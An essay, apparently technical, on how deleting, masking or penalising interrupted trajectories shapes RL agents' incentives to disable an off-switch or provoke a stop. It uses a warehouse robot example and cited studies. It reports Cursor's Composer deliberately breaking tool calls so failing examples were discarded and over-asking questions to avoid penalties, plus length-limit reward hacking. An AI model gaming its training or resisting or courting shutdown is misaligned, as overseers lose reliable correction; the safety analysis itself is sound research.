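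To check this on hospital data, they took 4,490 complete records of sepsis patients and deleted the later part of some of them, using a rule they designed to mimic early discharge of patients who were doing well. The complete records put the value of the existing treatment policy at 1.08. Using only the remaining steps gave an estimate of 0.50, and a correction based on a shadow variable gave 0.99. A team could do the same with completed agent runs to see how much error a suspected stopping rule could cause.

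### Treating interventions as negative reward

Much work in robotics takes the opposite approach and trains the robot to avoid interventions. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of −1 to the transition just before an intervention and 0 to every other transition, with no task reward. Its premise is that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well, so the timing of an intervention may be more informative than the correction. For example, a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision shows that something went wrong earlier, but not how the car should have driven.

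The approach works when interventions follow bad actions. In simulation, Luo and colleagues compared a supervisor who usually intervened when the robot's action was clearly worse than the supervisor's own with one who intervened at random. On a scale where 100 represents a good expert, a simulated walking robot corrected by an expert who scored only about 20 reached 103 under the first supervisor and 19 under the random one. A real robot arm with a human supervisor learned in about 20 minutes to insert a peg with a 100% success rate. A team that discards all its records of stops may therefore lose useful evidence about the model's conduct.

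The incentive is clear, however, because the training objective is only to avoid interventions. In the warehouse, sorting would score 0. Going outside would average −0.5 in the rain version and −0.45 in the fault version, so disabling the switch would raise those averages by 0.5 and 0.45. The robot would stay inside in both versions, however valuable the boxes outside were, because their value doesn't count toward its score.

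Pronovost and colleagues studied how training a policy to avoid interventions goes wrong even when nobody objects to that incentive. They describe each policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action. The possible visit frequencies form a many-sided solid, and the policies with the fewest interventions make up one face. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, that face shrinks to a single point, and avoiding interventions is the same as doing the task. If the supervisor stops only one specific blunder, the face is large and includes many useless policies. The researchers measure how informative the interventions are by how much the true task reward can vary across the face.

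In one experiment, the supervisor stopped a simulated moon lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid these stops by landing gently or by never going near the ground, and the policy trained with RLIF learned to stay in the air.

The researchers also varied the supervisor's tolerance for poor actions. RLIF did well under a strict supervisor and got worse as tolerance increased. It also did worse when stops were delayed, landing successfully 62% of the time when they came immediately and about 1% when they came 32 steps late, although the decline between the two was uneven.

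Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning or RIFT, starts from a policy $\pi_0$ that already knows something about the task, for example from imitating demonstrations. It maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of an intervention, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's choices depart from the old one's, and $\omega$ sets the weight of that departure. Among the many ways to avoid being stopped, RIFT thus prefers those that resemble the starting policy. It landed in at least 99% of attempts at every delay tested, up to 64 steps. It also coped when the supervisor missed 99% of the moments that called for a stop, with a success rate of 95%.

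Mistaken stops did more damage than missed ones because, besides weakening the signal, a mistaken stop also hides what would have happened next in the run. When even a good run had a 99% chance of being stopped by mistake, the success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's. All the supervisors in these experiments were simulated.

RIFT is better at the task, but it does not remove the incentive. The term $-\phi$ is still in the objective, and a policy that disabled the switch would avoid this penalty. The weight $\omega$ is also small, 0.001 for the lander. Suppose a rain robot starts out fetching boxes from outside on 90% of its trips, and half of those trips are interrupted. At that weight, if it switched entirely to sorting, it would lose about 0.002 for departing from its old policy but avoid an expected intervention penalty of 0.45 per trip, so it would stay inside.

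The lander behaved similarly when the researchers extended the stopping rule to descents an expert would normally make. RIFT learned to come down more slowly than the expert and to circle back for a second attempt if the first failed. It still landed, but it had changed a sound way of landing to suit the supervisor.

Zhang and colleagues instead add a reward of +10 for completing the task, but they still give −1 for the transition before an intervention. Their method also chooses actions by their worse possible outcomes to make interventions less likely. It reached a 94% success rate on a simulated box-arranging task, clearly outperforming RLIF.

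### Estimating the stop probability

A supervisor may put up with several small annoyances before ending a run. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this as a Termination Markov Decision Process. An outside observer assigns a hidden cost $c$ to each action in each state, and the costs add up over the run. At step $h$, the observer ends the run with probability

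$$\rho_h = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_h}}, \qquad x_h = \sum_{t=1}^{h} c(s_t,a_t) - b$$

where $b$ sets the observer's patience. For illustration, let $b$ be 4 and let each annoyance cost 1. The chance of a stop at a given step is then 2% with no annoyances so far, 12% after two, 50% after four and 88% after six. Costs can be negative, so good conduct can make up for earlier mistakes.

The costs are hidden, but a team can estimate them from ordinary logs by choosing the values that make the observed pattern of stops most likely. Apart from a term that keeps the costs small, the quantity to maximise is

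$$\sum_{\text{steps without a stop}} \log(1-\rho_h) \;+\; \sum_{\text{steps with a stop}} \log \rho_h$$

The log should include steps where no stop occurred, because each one counts as evidence. The estimates are weakest where stops are nearly certain or nearly impossible, because one more annoyance then hardly changes the probability of a stop. A follow-up paper, *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2023), lets the effect of old events fade.

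The 2022 method was tested on a driving game in which the agent earned reward for overtaking. Five people supplied 512 examples of where they would end the ride because of "continual discomfort", and a model trained on these examples simulated the passenger. The method earned an average reward of 8.3, compared with 4.9 for a standard policy gradient.

It gets there by using the stop probability as a discount. With $C$ as the accumulated cost, the value of an action is

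$$Q(s,a,C) = r(s,a) + \big(1-\rho(C)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a',C')\big]$$

so future reward counts only to the extent that the agent expects to be running to collect it. Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and earning reward are aligned goals, because an agent that survives longer earns more. That is reasonable if the only way to survive is to drive more comfortably. But the same formula would reward an agent for disabling the passenger's stop button. In the rain version, a completed outside trip is worth 1 and has a 0.5 chance of surviving, so discounting gives 0.5, exactly as in the untreated log.

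A team can keep the estimate without applying the discount, and use the estimated probabilities as the stop probabilities that later corrections need. These estimates are reliable only if the log records whatever made the observer uncomfortable. If passengers dislike a noise that nobody records, the method will wrongly attribute their discomfort to the manoeuvres that accompanied the noise.

### Giving conduct its own label

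These findings suggest that the team should score the conduct that led to a stop under its own label and leave the stop itself out of the score. If an agent deleted a user's files and the user stopped it, the deletion should get the same penalty as if the user had never noticed.

In the warehouse, a reviewer could inspect the record of every outside trip, including the completed ones, and score it 1 if the robot was working properly and 0 if it had a fault. In the rain version, all 500 outside trips would score 1, for an average of 1. In the fault version, half would score 1 and half 0, for an average of 0.5. Both averages are correct, and disabling the switch would not raise either one, because the labels would be the same if nobody could stop the robot.

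The result depends on reviewing completed trips as well as stopped ones. Suppose the team reviews only stopped trips in the fault version and scores each fault it finds at −1. Faulty trips that ran to the end keep their reward of 0. The outside average is then (250 − 225)/500, or 0.05. A robot that disabled the switch would avoid the reviews and average 0.5, so the incentive to disable it returns to +0.45. If reviewing every trip is impractical, the team can review a random sample chosen without regard to whether anyone stopped the trip. It should also hide stops from the reviewers, who might otherwise judge stopped trips more harshly.

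The warehouse example makes this look easier than it usually is, because the robot's state determines what reward the whole trip would have received. In most tasks, the team can label the first half of a run and still not know how the second half would have gone. The rule keeps the stop from counting as a penalty, but the team still needs a way to handle the missing half.

The rule fails when the stop is the only evidence of bad conduct. The user who saw a broken web page may have left without giving a reason, and a reviewer may find nothing wrong in the code. A stop that comes in time can also prevent the harm that would have shown it was needed. In some of these cases the team can score the danger directly, for example from a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle when the driver took over. In others the team must either lose the evidence or let the stop count.

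A compromise is to estimate costs from past stops, as Tennenholtz and colleagues do, and apply them as labels to all runs, stopped or not. A robot that disabled its switch would still be penalized for conduct that used to get it stopped. But the team has to sort the stops by cause first. A cost model fitted to the rain log without the weather would assign a cost to going outside, which would restore the original penalty in another form. The team also has to keep stops from tampered runs out of later fits. Otherwise the estimated costs would fall once a robot had disabled its switch, and the next round of training would reward it for disabling it.

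## Deleting or masking interrupted trajectories

A team that scores conduct separately from the stop must still decide how to handle runs that were cut short. The easiest option is to leave them out. Deletion removes an interrupted trajectory from the data before any calculation, while masking keeps it in the batch but sets its contribution to the loss to zero. Both remove the zero reward that a shutdown leaves in the log, but neither makes training neutral toward shutdown in general, and on some logs they give the model an incentive to get itself stopped.

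### How deletion can favour shutdown

Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias, and they point to an example in which an agent chooses between two actions, $a$ and $b$. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per step, $a$ is worth $\gamma/3$ and $b$ is worth $\gamma/2$, so the agent should choose $b$. These values would arise if, for instance, $b$ led to a reward of 1/2 on the next step, while $a$ led half the time to a good state with a reward of 2/3 and half the time to a bad state with no reward.

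Suppose an operator interrupts the agent whenever it enters the bad state, and the team deletes each interrupted episode in full. The only remaining episodes with $a$ are those that reached the good state, so the estimated value of $a$ rises to $2\gamma/3$. The agent now prefers $a$, and the operator has to stop it more often. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the team deletes the interrupted episodes from every new batch too.

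The interruptions don't have to be certain. If the operator interrupts a share $q$ of the episodes that reach the bad state, the remaining episodes with $a$ have an average reward, before discounting, of

$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-q)}=\frac{2}{3(2-q)}$$

With these numbers, the estimate for $a$ exceeds the estimate of 1/2 for $b$ once the operator stops more than two thirds of the bad episodes. Reweighting the remaining episodes may not correct this. Armstrong, in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, proves that one standard form of reweighting can fail to find the right values even if the agent generates every possible episode infinitely often.

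The fault version of the warehouse has the same structure as this example. If the team deletes the interrupted trips and values each job by its average return, outside trips appear to earn 0.91 instead of their true 0.5. The value of disabling the switch is therefore 0.5 − 0.91, or about −0.41, which gives the robot an incentive to seek shutdown. The robot also wrongly chooses outside trips over sorting, which earns 0.6.

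In the rain version, deleting interrupted trajectories leaves the average for going outside at its correct value of 1, because the stops are independent of what a trip would have earned. The value of disabling the switch is 0, and the robot correctly goes outside.

### Deleting steps instead of whole runs

Deletion does less damage if the team removes only the interrupted steps. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues studied this for several agents that learn side by side. In their example, two self-driving cars travel on a narrow road, and the front car's passenger sometimes takes over and brakes. The car behind learns to follow too closely, because this makes the passenger afraid to brake, so both cars go faster.

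An agent that sees only its own actions can't tell whether its reward changed because somebody interrupted another agent. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore give every agent a signal when an interruption occurs and delete the steps that carry the signal. They prove that the remaining steps show the same chances of each next state and reward as an environment without interruptions. The proof needs the following condition:

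$$P(\text{stop} \mid s, a, r, s') = P(\text{stop} \mid s, a)$$

Here $s$ and $a$ are the state and action, and $r$ and $s'$ are the reward and next state that follow. Given $s$ and $a$, whether a stop occurred must be independent of $r$ and $s'$. This can hold when the operator decides before seeing the outcome, but it fails if the operator stops agents when they arrive in a particular state, and the agent then learns that this state can't be reached.

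In the fault version, the result again depends on the sensor reading. Suppose the log records going outside as one step, the appearance of a fault as the next state, and the operator's stop as an interruption of the following step. If the team deletes only the interrupted step, the fault readings stay in the log, and a method that learns values step by step can use them to reach the correct average of 0.5. Deleting the whole trajectory removes the faults along with the stops, and the estimate returns to 0.91.

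El Mhamdi and colleagues proved their result for agents that keep a table of values and update it one step at a time. They left neural networks to later work and expected that a network might overfit the states that interruptions push the agents into. The result doesn't carry over directly to the policy gradient, which credits an action with everything that happens later in the run.

### What a mask does in the policy gradient

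Let $m_i$ be 1 if trajectory $i$ is complete and 0 if somebody interrupted it. With a mask, the policy-gradient update becomes

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i m_i\,(G_i-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

where $G_i$ is the return of trajectory $i$, $b$ is the baseline, and $\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the model's actions in that trajectory. An interrupted trajectory contributes zero. But a trajectory without a mask also contributes zero if its return happens to equal the baseline. Masking therefore produces the same update as keeping every interrupted trajectory and giving it a return of exactly $b$.

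It follows that a stop costs the model something when the run was heading for more than the baseline, and benefits it when the run was heading for less. Suppose the operator stops a share $q$ of runs, and these runs would have earned $\bar G_{\text{stopped}}$ on average if they had continued. Then

$$\text{value of disabling} = q\,(\bar G_{\text{stopped}} - b)$$

The baseline stays fixed in this calculation, because one trip hardly changes an average over a thousand.

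In the rain version, the mean return of the completed trips is (300 + 250)/750, or 0.733. The operator stops half the outside trips, each of which would have earned 1, so the value of disabling the switch is 0.5 × (1 − 0.733), or about +0.13. The mask removes most of the original +0.5. It also corrects the choice of job, since outside trips now have an average advantage of +0.13 and inside trips −0.13. But a robot that found an easy way to jam the switch would still gain from using it.

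In the fault version, 775 trips are complete, and their mean return is (300 + 250)/775, or 0.710. The operator stops 45% of outside trips, and the stopped trips would all have earned 0. The value of disabling the switch is therefore 0.45 × (0 − 0.710), or about −0.32. Outside trips have an average advantage of +0.11 and inside trips −0.11, so the update trains an unreliable robot to go outside. A robot that could detect its own fault would gain 0.71 by getting the operator to stop it.

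Deletion gave 0 and −0.41 on the same two logs because averaging returns for each job implicitly assigns a missing outside trip the mean return of the other outside trips, whereas the mask assigns it the mean return of all completed trips, including the sorting.

### Three choices of baseline

In ordinary policy-gradient training, the baseline reduces noise without changing the average update, because the term it adds averages to zero over all the runs the model produces. A mask leaves only the runs that nobody stopped. If the model's actions affect the chance of a stop, the term no longer averages to zero over the remaining runs, and the choice of baseline changes what the model learns.

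With no baseline ($b = 0$), a masked run counts as a run that earned 0. The interrupted warehouse trips already had a return of 0, so masking them leaves the value of disabling the switch at +0.5 in the rain version and 0 in the fault version. The result also depends on where the team sets zero on its reward scale. If it subtracts 1 from every reward, a good outside trip earns 0 and a failed one earns −1. This shouldn't matter, because the differences between trips stay the same, but with the mask in place the value of disabling the switch becomes 0 in the rain version and −0.45 in the fault version.

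Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded actions, also has no baseline. It treats every run the team keeps as if it had a return of 1 and every masked run as if it had a return of 0. Suppose the warehouse team trains the robot to imitate all its completed trips in the rain log. Outside trips make up half the log but only 250 of the 750 completed trips, so the new robot goes outside a third of the time. If the team repeats the process in the same weather, that share falls to a fifth after the second round and a ninth after the third, even though the training uses no reward.

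Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method that samples several attempts at the same prompt and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Masking an attempt then has the same effect as giving it the average reward. Because that average is lower for hard prompts, the model doesn't gain from a shutdown merely because a prompt is hard. However, deployment logs seldom contain such groups, because most users make a request only once.

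A baseline for each prompt also leaves the model an incentive to avoid or provoke stops during a run. Attempts at a coding task might earn 0.5 on average, with maintenance stops hitting them at random. An agent whose tests are passing might expect 0.9 and lose 0.4 if stopped, while one that has broken the build might expect 0.1 and gain 0.4. These effects can cancel, so that disabling the switch has an average value of 0. But a model that can tell how well it is doing still gains by avoiding stops in good runs and provoking them in bad ones, and a team that computes only the average will miss this.

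Masked runs can also affect the baseline. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching the web. It masked the roughly 10% to 15% of runs that hit a limit on tokens or turns before giving an answer, but still counted them in the group average with a reward of −0.2. If two runs in a group of 16 hit a limit and the other 14 average 0.5, the baseline falls from 0.5 to 0.41. The lower baseline brings back part of the penalty for being cut off. A team may want that for runs that are too long, but for shutdowns the mask was supposed to remove that penalty.

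A baseline that depends on the state at the cut credits an interrupted run with the reward the model could expect from the point where it stopped, so on average the model neither gains nor loses by the stop. In the warehouse, this value would be 1 for a trip stopped by rain and 0 for a trip with a fault, if the log records faults. Disabling the switch is then worth nothing in either version. Without the fault reading, the best estimate from completed trips is 0.91 for any outside trip, and the value of disabling the switch in the fault version goes back to −0.41.

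Masking the whole run can't achieve this, because it removes every action from the loss, including the early ones that turned a poor position into a promising one. The team would have to keep those actions in the loss and credit them with the estimated value when the run was interrupted, which is compensation rather than masking.

| Treatment | What an interrupted outside trip counts as (rain, fault) | Value of disabling, rain | Value of disabling, fault |
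|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, returns averaged for each job | 1, 0.91 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Masking, no baseline | 0, 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Masking, baseline includes the zeros of stopped trips | 0.55, 0.55 | +0.23 | −0.25 |
| Masking, baseline is the mean completed return | 0.733, 0.710 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| Value at the cut, faults recorded | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

With any single baseline between 0 and 1, masking leaves an incentive to avoid shutdown in the rain version and to seek it in the fault version. Adjusting the baseline weakens one incentive but strengthens the other.

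### The broken tool calls at Cursor

A deployed model can exploit a filter of this kind. Cursor's coding model, Composer, has to call tools to read files or run terminal commands. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to break a call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, because it would then never receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by including broken tool calls as negative examples.

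Masking gave Composer an incentive to break its calls on hard requests. If requests earn 0.6 on average and one is expected to earn only 0.2, getting that example discarded avoids a shortfall of 0.4. On an easy request, getting the example discarded would lose reward. Composer broke its calls selectively, on the tasks where doing so helped. Jackson and colleagues don't say how often this happened or how they established that the broken calls were deliberate, so the case shows that a model can learn to get examples discarded, but not how quickly.

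This is close evidence for shutdown because the main elements are the same. The company trained on records from real users and left some out for a reason that seemed unrelated to quality, so training favored getting a record excluded when the model was doing badly. There is no obvious reason the training update would treat a record discarded because of a shutdown differently from one discarded because of a syntax error.

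Shutdowns differ from this case in two ways. Composer caused the exclusion with a single malformed output, without anyone interrupting it. To get the same benefit from a shutdown, a model has to influence a person or a monitoring system, which takes more steps and works less reliably. Models also produce malformed calls by accident, so the early logs probably contained plenty of examples for the update to reinforce. Models may provoke users into pressing stop less often, although an agent that keeps repeating the same steps or deletes the wrong file will do so unintentionally.

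Composer also learned to avoid penalties without a filter. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function didn't discourage asking too much. Without a change, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function. A model might similarly learn to hand work back to the user, or to ask whether it should stop, if runs that end this way avoid a bad score.

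*SimpleTIR* (2025) uses a similar filter to train models that solve problems by writing and running code over several turns. It masks a whole trajectory if any turn contains neither a complete code block nor a final answer, partly so that good early turns aren't penalized for a later collapse. But the mask also keeps those turns from earning credit, and a model heading for a wrong answer would do better to produce an empty turn whenever its other attempts at the problem had done well.

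*ClawGym II* (2026) trains agents inside an existing software framework that regenerates a response after a malformed tool call. The pipeline discards the abandoned attempt, which is fairly harmless because the agent continues from the new one and still gets a score for the task. But it also discards an entire run if retries have split it into too many branches. The stated reason is to keep corrupted signals out of training while losing only a little data. An agent that is doing badly could therefore get its whole run discarded by producing enough malformed calls.

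### Whether a shutdown can count as a negative example

Cursor could fix its problem by penalising the broken call because the call was a mistake made by the model alone. Zeng and colleagues make the same distinction within a single pipeline. They mask runs that hit a limit, but immediately end and penalise runs in which the model makes a tool call in an invalid format. In an earlier version, they returned an error message and let the model continue. A larger model coped with this, but a smaller one often collapsed after about 40 training steps and produced large numbers of malformed calls.

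The equivalent fix for shutdowns would be to give every interrupted trajectory a negative reward. That removes the incentive to seek shutdown but creates a strong incentive to avoid it. With a reward of −1 for every stopped trip, the average outside return in the rain version would be (250 − 250)/500, or 0, compared with 1 if nobody could stop the robot. The value of disabling the switch would be +1, twice the value in the untreated log. In the fault version it would be +0.45.

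The fix therefore applies only to the conduct that led to the stop, which is scored under its own label whether or not anyone intervened. This prevents a model from escaping a low score by getting itself stopped through behaviour that a reviewer can recognise. If the behaviour looks like ordinary work, the mask still gives a failing run the average score.

A team could also mask only the stops that the model cannot influence, such as server restarts. The model then can't get a failing run excluded by causing a stop. This mask can still bias training towards short runs, because restarts cut off more of the long ones. Suppose the risk is again 1% per step, the baseline is 0.7, and the model can solve a task either in 10 steps for a return of 0.8 or in 100 steps for a return of 0.9. The short method finishes without a restart 90% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.90 × 0.1, or +0.09.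 The long method does so 37% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.37 × 0.2, or +0.07. The update therefore favours the short method, even though the long one gives a better result.

### Masking part of a run

A team can mask part of an interrupted trajectory and train on the rest. It may be able to judge the steps before the interruption without knowing how the run would have ended. *ToolMind Technical Report* (2025) describes masking individual turns in a dataset of conversations in which a model uses tools. One language model first discards conversations that miss the user's goal or are incoherent. Another then judges each turn in the remaining conversations, and the pipeline masks the faulty turns and keeps the rest.

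Such a mask suits supervised fine-tuning particularly well. In the rain log, the decision to go outside came before the shutdown. If the team keeps that decision and masks only what came after the stop, the model trains on 500 decisions to go out and 500 to stay in. The drift indoors disappears because whether the team keeps a decision no longer depends on what happened later.

In reinforcement learning, partial scores can still penalize shutdown, depending on how the team assigns credit. Suppose a task has ten steps that earn 0.1 each, and someone stops the model after the fourth. If the team credits the first action with all the reward from that point on, the shutdown lowers that action's credit from 1 to 0.4. If each action gets only its own score, the first action gets 0.1 with or without the shutdown. The scores for the steps before the shutdown then give the model no incentive to disable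 the switch. But training can no longer reward an early step for making a later one possible, unless whoever scores the early step takes that into account.

The same problem affects partial-progress scores for whole runs. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that works in a Linux terminal and rewarded it for the number of automatic checks its finished work passed. A team could also run such checks on an interrupted task, but an agent stopped after passing six checks would lose credit for four if it would otherwise have passed ten. The count is therefore safe only if the team compares it with the number of checks other runs had passed by the same point.

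Another kind of partial mask covers the tokens that the model did not write. An agent's log contains search results, error messages and replies from users, and without such a mask the model would be trained on them as if they were its own actions. Zeng and colleagues mask tool responses for this reason, and Yang and colleagues train only on tokens that their model generated. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this token mask and also masks whole runs that exceed a limit or give no final answer.

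For interrupted trajectories, the token mask should cover the stop order, any notice that the run has ended, and everything an operator did after taking over. Otherwise the model may learn to write its own stop orders or take credit for the operator's corrections. But this mask doesn't change the return. If the shutdown lowered the reward, the lower return still applies to every token the model wrote, and the value of disabling the switch in the rain log is still +0.5. A team that says it masks interruptions should therefore specify whether it masks the interruption's text or its effect on the reward.

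Sometimes a stopped task resumes later, perhaps with a newer version of the model. The pipeline in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) handles runs that span several versions by masking the part an outdated version wrote. It keeps the rest if a large enough share of the tokens is recent, and otherwise drops the run. The aim was to avoid wasting computation already spent on long runs. The same approach would let a team train on the part of a task completed after it resumes, provided the reward for the whole task doesn't penalize the pause.

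### What the data lose

In the rain version, deleting or masking whole runs halves the warehouse team's evidence about going outside, which makes its estimate of that job's value about 1.4 times as uncertain wherever returns vary. In the fault version, the team loses 225 of the 250 faulty trips, which leaves only 25 examples for training the robot to recover from faults.

Deletion also removes more data from some tasks than from others. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give a general rule for filters on prompts. If tasks of type $x$ make up a share $d(x)$ of the original work and the filter keeps them in proportion to $w(x)$, training optimises for a mixture proportional to $w(x)\,d(x)$. For example, if half of a team's tasks take 10 steps, half take 100, and every step carries a 1% risk of a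 restart, deleting the interrupted trajectories leaves long tasks as only 29% of the data. Gholipour and colleagues stress that good test results after such filtering show that the method worked in that setting, but don't guarantee that it still serves the original objective.

Yang and colleagues measured a loss of this kind in their training. To avoid waiting for slow runs, their system starts more runs than it needs, takes the first 512 to finish and cancels the others. In one step it cancelled 48 of 561 runs, or 9%, while the counter of completed runs showed a full batch. The cancelled runs were concentrated in the hardest types of task, and the finished model's remaining failures were on similar tasks, with hundreds of turns and frequent timeouts. They kept the method because it saves time, but they consider its effect on long tasks an unresolved trade-off.

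When training compares several attempts at the same prompt, masking also weakens the comparisons that remain. The model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all get the same reward. For a task that the model solves nine times out of ten, Gholipour and colleagues calculate that this happens in about 43% of groups of eight. If a mask removes half the attempts at random and leaves groups of four, the figure rises to 66%.

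Some of the lost coverage can be recovered. *RollPacker* (2025) describes a training system that aborts slow prompts but queues them to run in full later, so that long tasks stay in the data. The pipeline in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* generates several batches' worth of runs before its first training step, which gives long runs time to finish. A team training on deployment logs could similarly repeat interrupted tasks in a simulated environment where nobody stops the model.

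But if the team restarts each task from the beginning, some trips that would have failed will succeed. In the fault version, half of the 225 repeated trips would turn out sound, and the outside average would be (250 + 112.5)/500, or 0.725, instead of 0.5, so the robot would again gain from being stopped. Restarting from the state saved at the cut gives the correct averages of 1 and 0.5, because a faulty robot is still faulty when it resumes. This is feasible for a coding agent in a sandbox that the team can restore, but much harder when the rest of the task depended on a live user.

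## What masking did in language models cut off by a length limit

The warehouse figures for masking are calculations, and Cursor gives no rates for its broken tool calls. The best-measured case of an outside stop affecting a language model's training signal comes from reinforcement learning for reasoning. The model works through a mathematics or programming problem in writing, and the training system cuts off any response that reaches a maximum number of tokens. A truncated response usually has no final answer, so an automatic checker marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound. The team can keep that penalty or mask the response. Masking these responses is called overlong filtering.

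Unlike a shutdown, a length limit is fixed, so the model can learn where it is, and it doesn't reflect a human judgement about the work. The model also can't disable the limit, but can reach it by writing more. The experiments therefore measure how often a model reaches the limit, not whether it would remove the limit if it could.

### What the penalty teaches

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters under a limit of 8K (about 8,000) tokens. At the start, the limit cut off about 40% of responses. They point out that the training score on a problem is a product:

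$$J = p_{\text{finish}} \times r_{\text{finish}}$$

Here $p_{\text{finish}}$ is the probability that a response ends within the limit, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ is the accuracy of the responses that do. Training can raise the score by increasing either factor. The average return for outside trips in the untreated rain log has the same form.

In this run, the model learned to finish within the length limit before its answers improved. Over the first 100 steps, the share of cut responses fell sharply and the overall score rose, but accuracy among finished responses dropped and began to recover only afterwards. The early gain in the score came mainly from avoiding the cutoff. Part of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because responses to hard problems that used to hit the limit now finished and were counted.

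Other studies with a penalty show the same movement away from the limit. *PAEC* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 3,072 tokens and no reward for cut responses, about a tenth of responses were too long at first and the share fell during training. In *DLER* (2025), a model that earned nothing for exceeding 4K tokens settled at an average of about 2K. On many hard problems, all 16 attempts ran past the limit and earned zero, so the model had no difference in reward to learn from. It learned mostly from easy problems with short answers.

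He and colleagues found the penalty less harmful. With a 32K-token limit at test time, their model was about as accurate on competition problems as before training, while its average response had shrunk from roughly 12,500 tokens to 5,400. When the researchers raised the training limit, responses grew longer again and accuracy improved.

### How often masked models hit the limit

He et al. also compared the penalty with two kinds of mask, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with an 8K limit and 16 responses per problem. One mask excluded truncated responses from the group average used as the baseline, and the other included them as zeros.

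The share of responses that were cut off fell with the penalty but rose steadily with the mask that left them out of the average. Under that mask, the overall training score declined even though finished responses became more accurate. The mask that kept their zeros in the average gave results in between. He et al. describe the rising share as a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits how it is scored in training instead of getting better at the task.

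The order of the three results matches the rule that a masked trajectory counts as if it had earned the baseline. Suppose the limit cuts off 6 of 16 responses, and 6 of the other 10 are correct. The table shows the situation of a model partway through a poor response that would have a 20% chance of being correct if it finished. The table leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

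| Treatment | Baseline | Advantage if it finishes | Advantage if cut off | Gain from finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.375 | −0.175 | −0.375 | +0.2 |
| Mask, zeros kept in the baseline | 0.375 | −0.175 | 0 | −0.175 |
| Mask, baseline from finished responses | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

Under either mask, the model does better by running past the limit than by finishing this response. If the response had a 90% chance of being correct, the model would still gain from finishing, by 0.9 with the penalty and by 0.525 and 0.3 with the masks. The incentive to run past the limit appears only when the work is going badly, as with Composer's broken tool calls.

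The extra cut responses don't prove that the model learned to use the limit as an escape, because responses often grow longer during this kind of training for other reasons. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found growth even on problems that the model always solved, where every advantage is zero and the update has nothing to reinforce. It suggests that habits learned on hard problems spread to easy ones. A mask removes the pressure that would otherwise hold this growth back. Distinguishing this drift from an escape would require checking whether the extra cut responses were mostly heading for a wrong answer. The overall share of cut responses, which He and colleagues plot, can't show that.

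Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, varied the proportion of cut responses that they masked when training models to write code. Their conditional truncation mask covers a random share of the responses that reach the limit, are correct or incomplete rather than wrong, and do not end in a repetition. They check for repetition by comparing a response's last 128 tokens with the 128 before. Masking a higher share made responses grow faster and settle closer to the limit. But masking 30% lengthened them about as fast as masking every cut response.

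This is surprising, because at 30% most of the qualifying responses still received the penalty. If the effect were proportional, growth would have been well below that under the full mask. Li and colleagues show the curves but don't explain the similarity. A team that masks only some of its interrupted trajectories should therefore not assume that the side effects will be proportionally smaller.

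Masking lengthens responses under some limits and shortens them under others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained two versions of Qwen3-8B under several limits. With a 20K limit, the masked models wrote longer responses than the unmasked ones, but with an 8K limit they tended to write shorter ones. The 8K result is hard to reconcile with the rising share of cut responses that He and colleagues saw at the same limit. One possible reason is that a cut response could still earn a reward in Liu, Liu and colleagues' study. Weaker models sometimes gave the correct answer, then rambled until they hit the limit, and still received full marks. Masking removes that reward, which would shorten responses. Nobody has tested this explanation.

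The same study looked for responses that repeat themselves and never end by searching backwards from the cut for repeated text. Without a mask, these made up a growing share of the instruction-tuned model's cut responses as training went on, but with a mask, the share dropped and stayed low. Liu, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had become better at ending its responses. However, the share would also fall if masking caused more responses without repetition to reach the limit.

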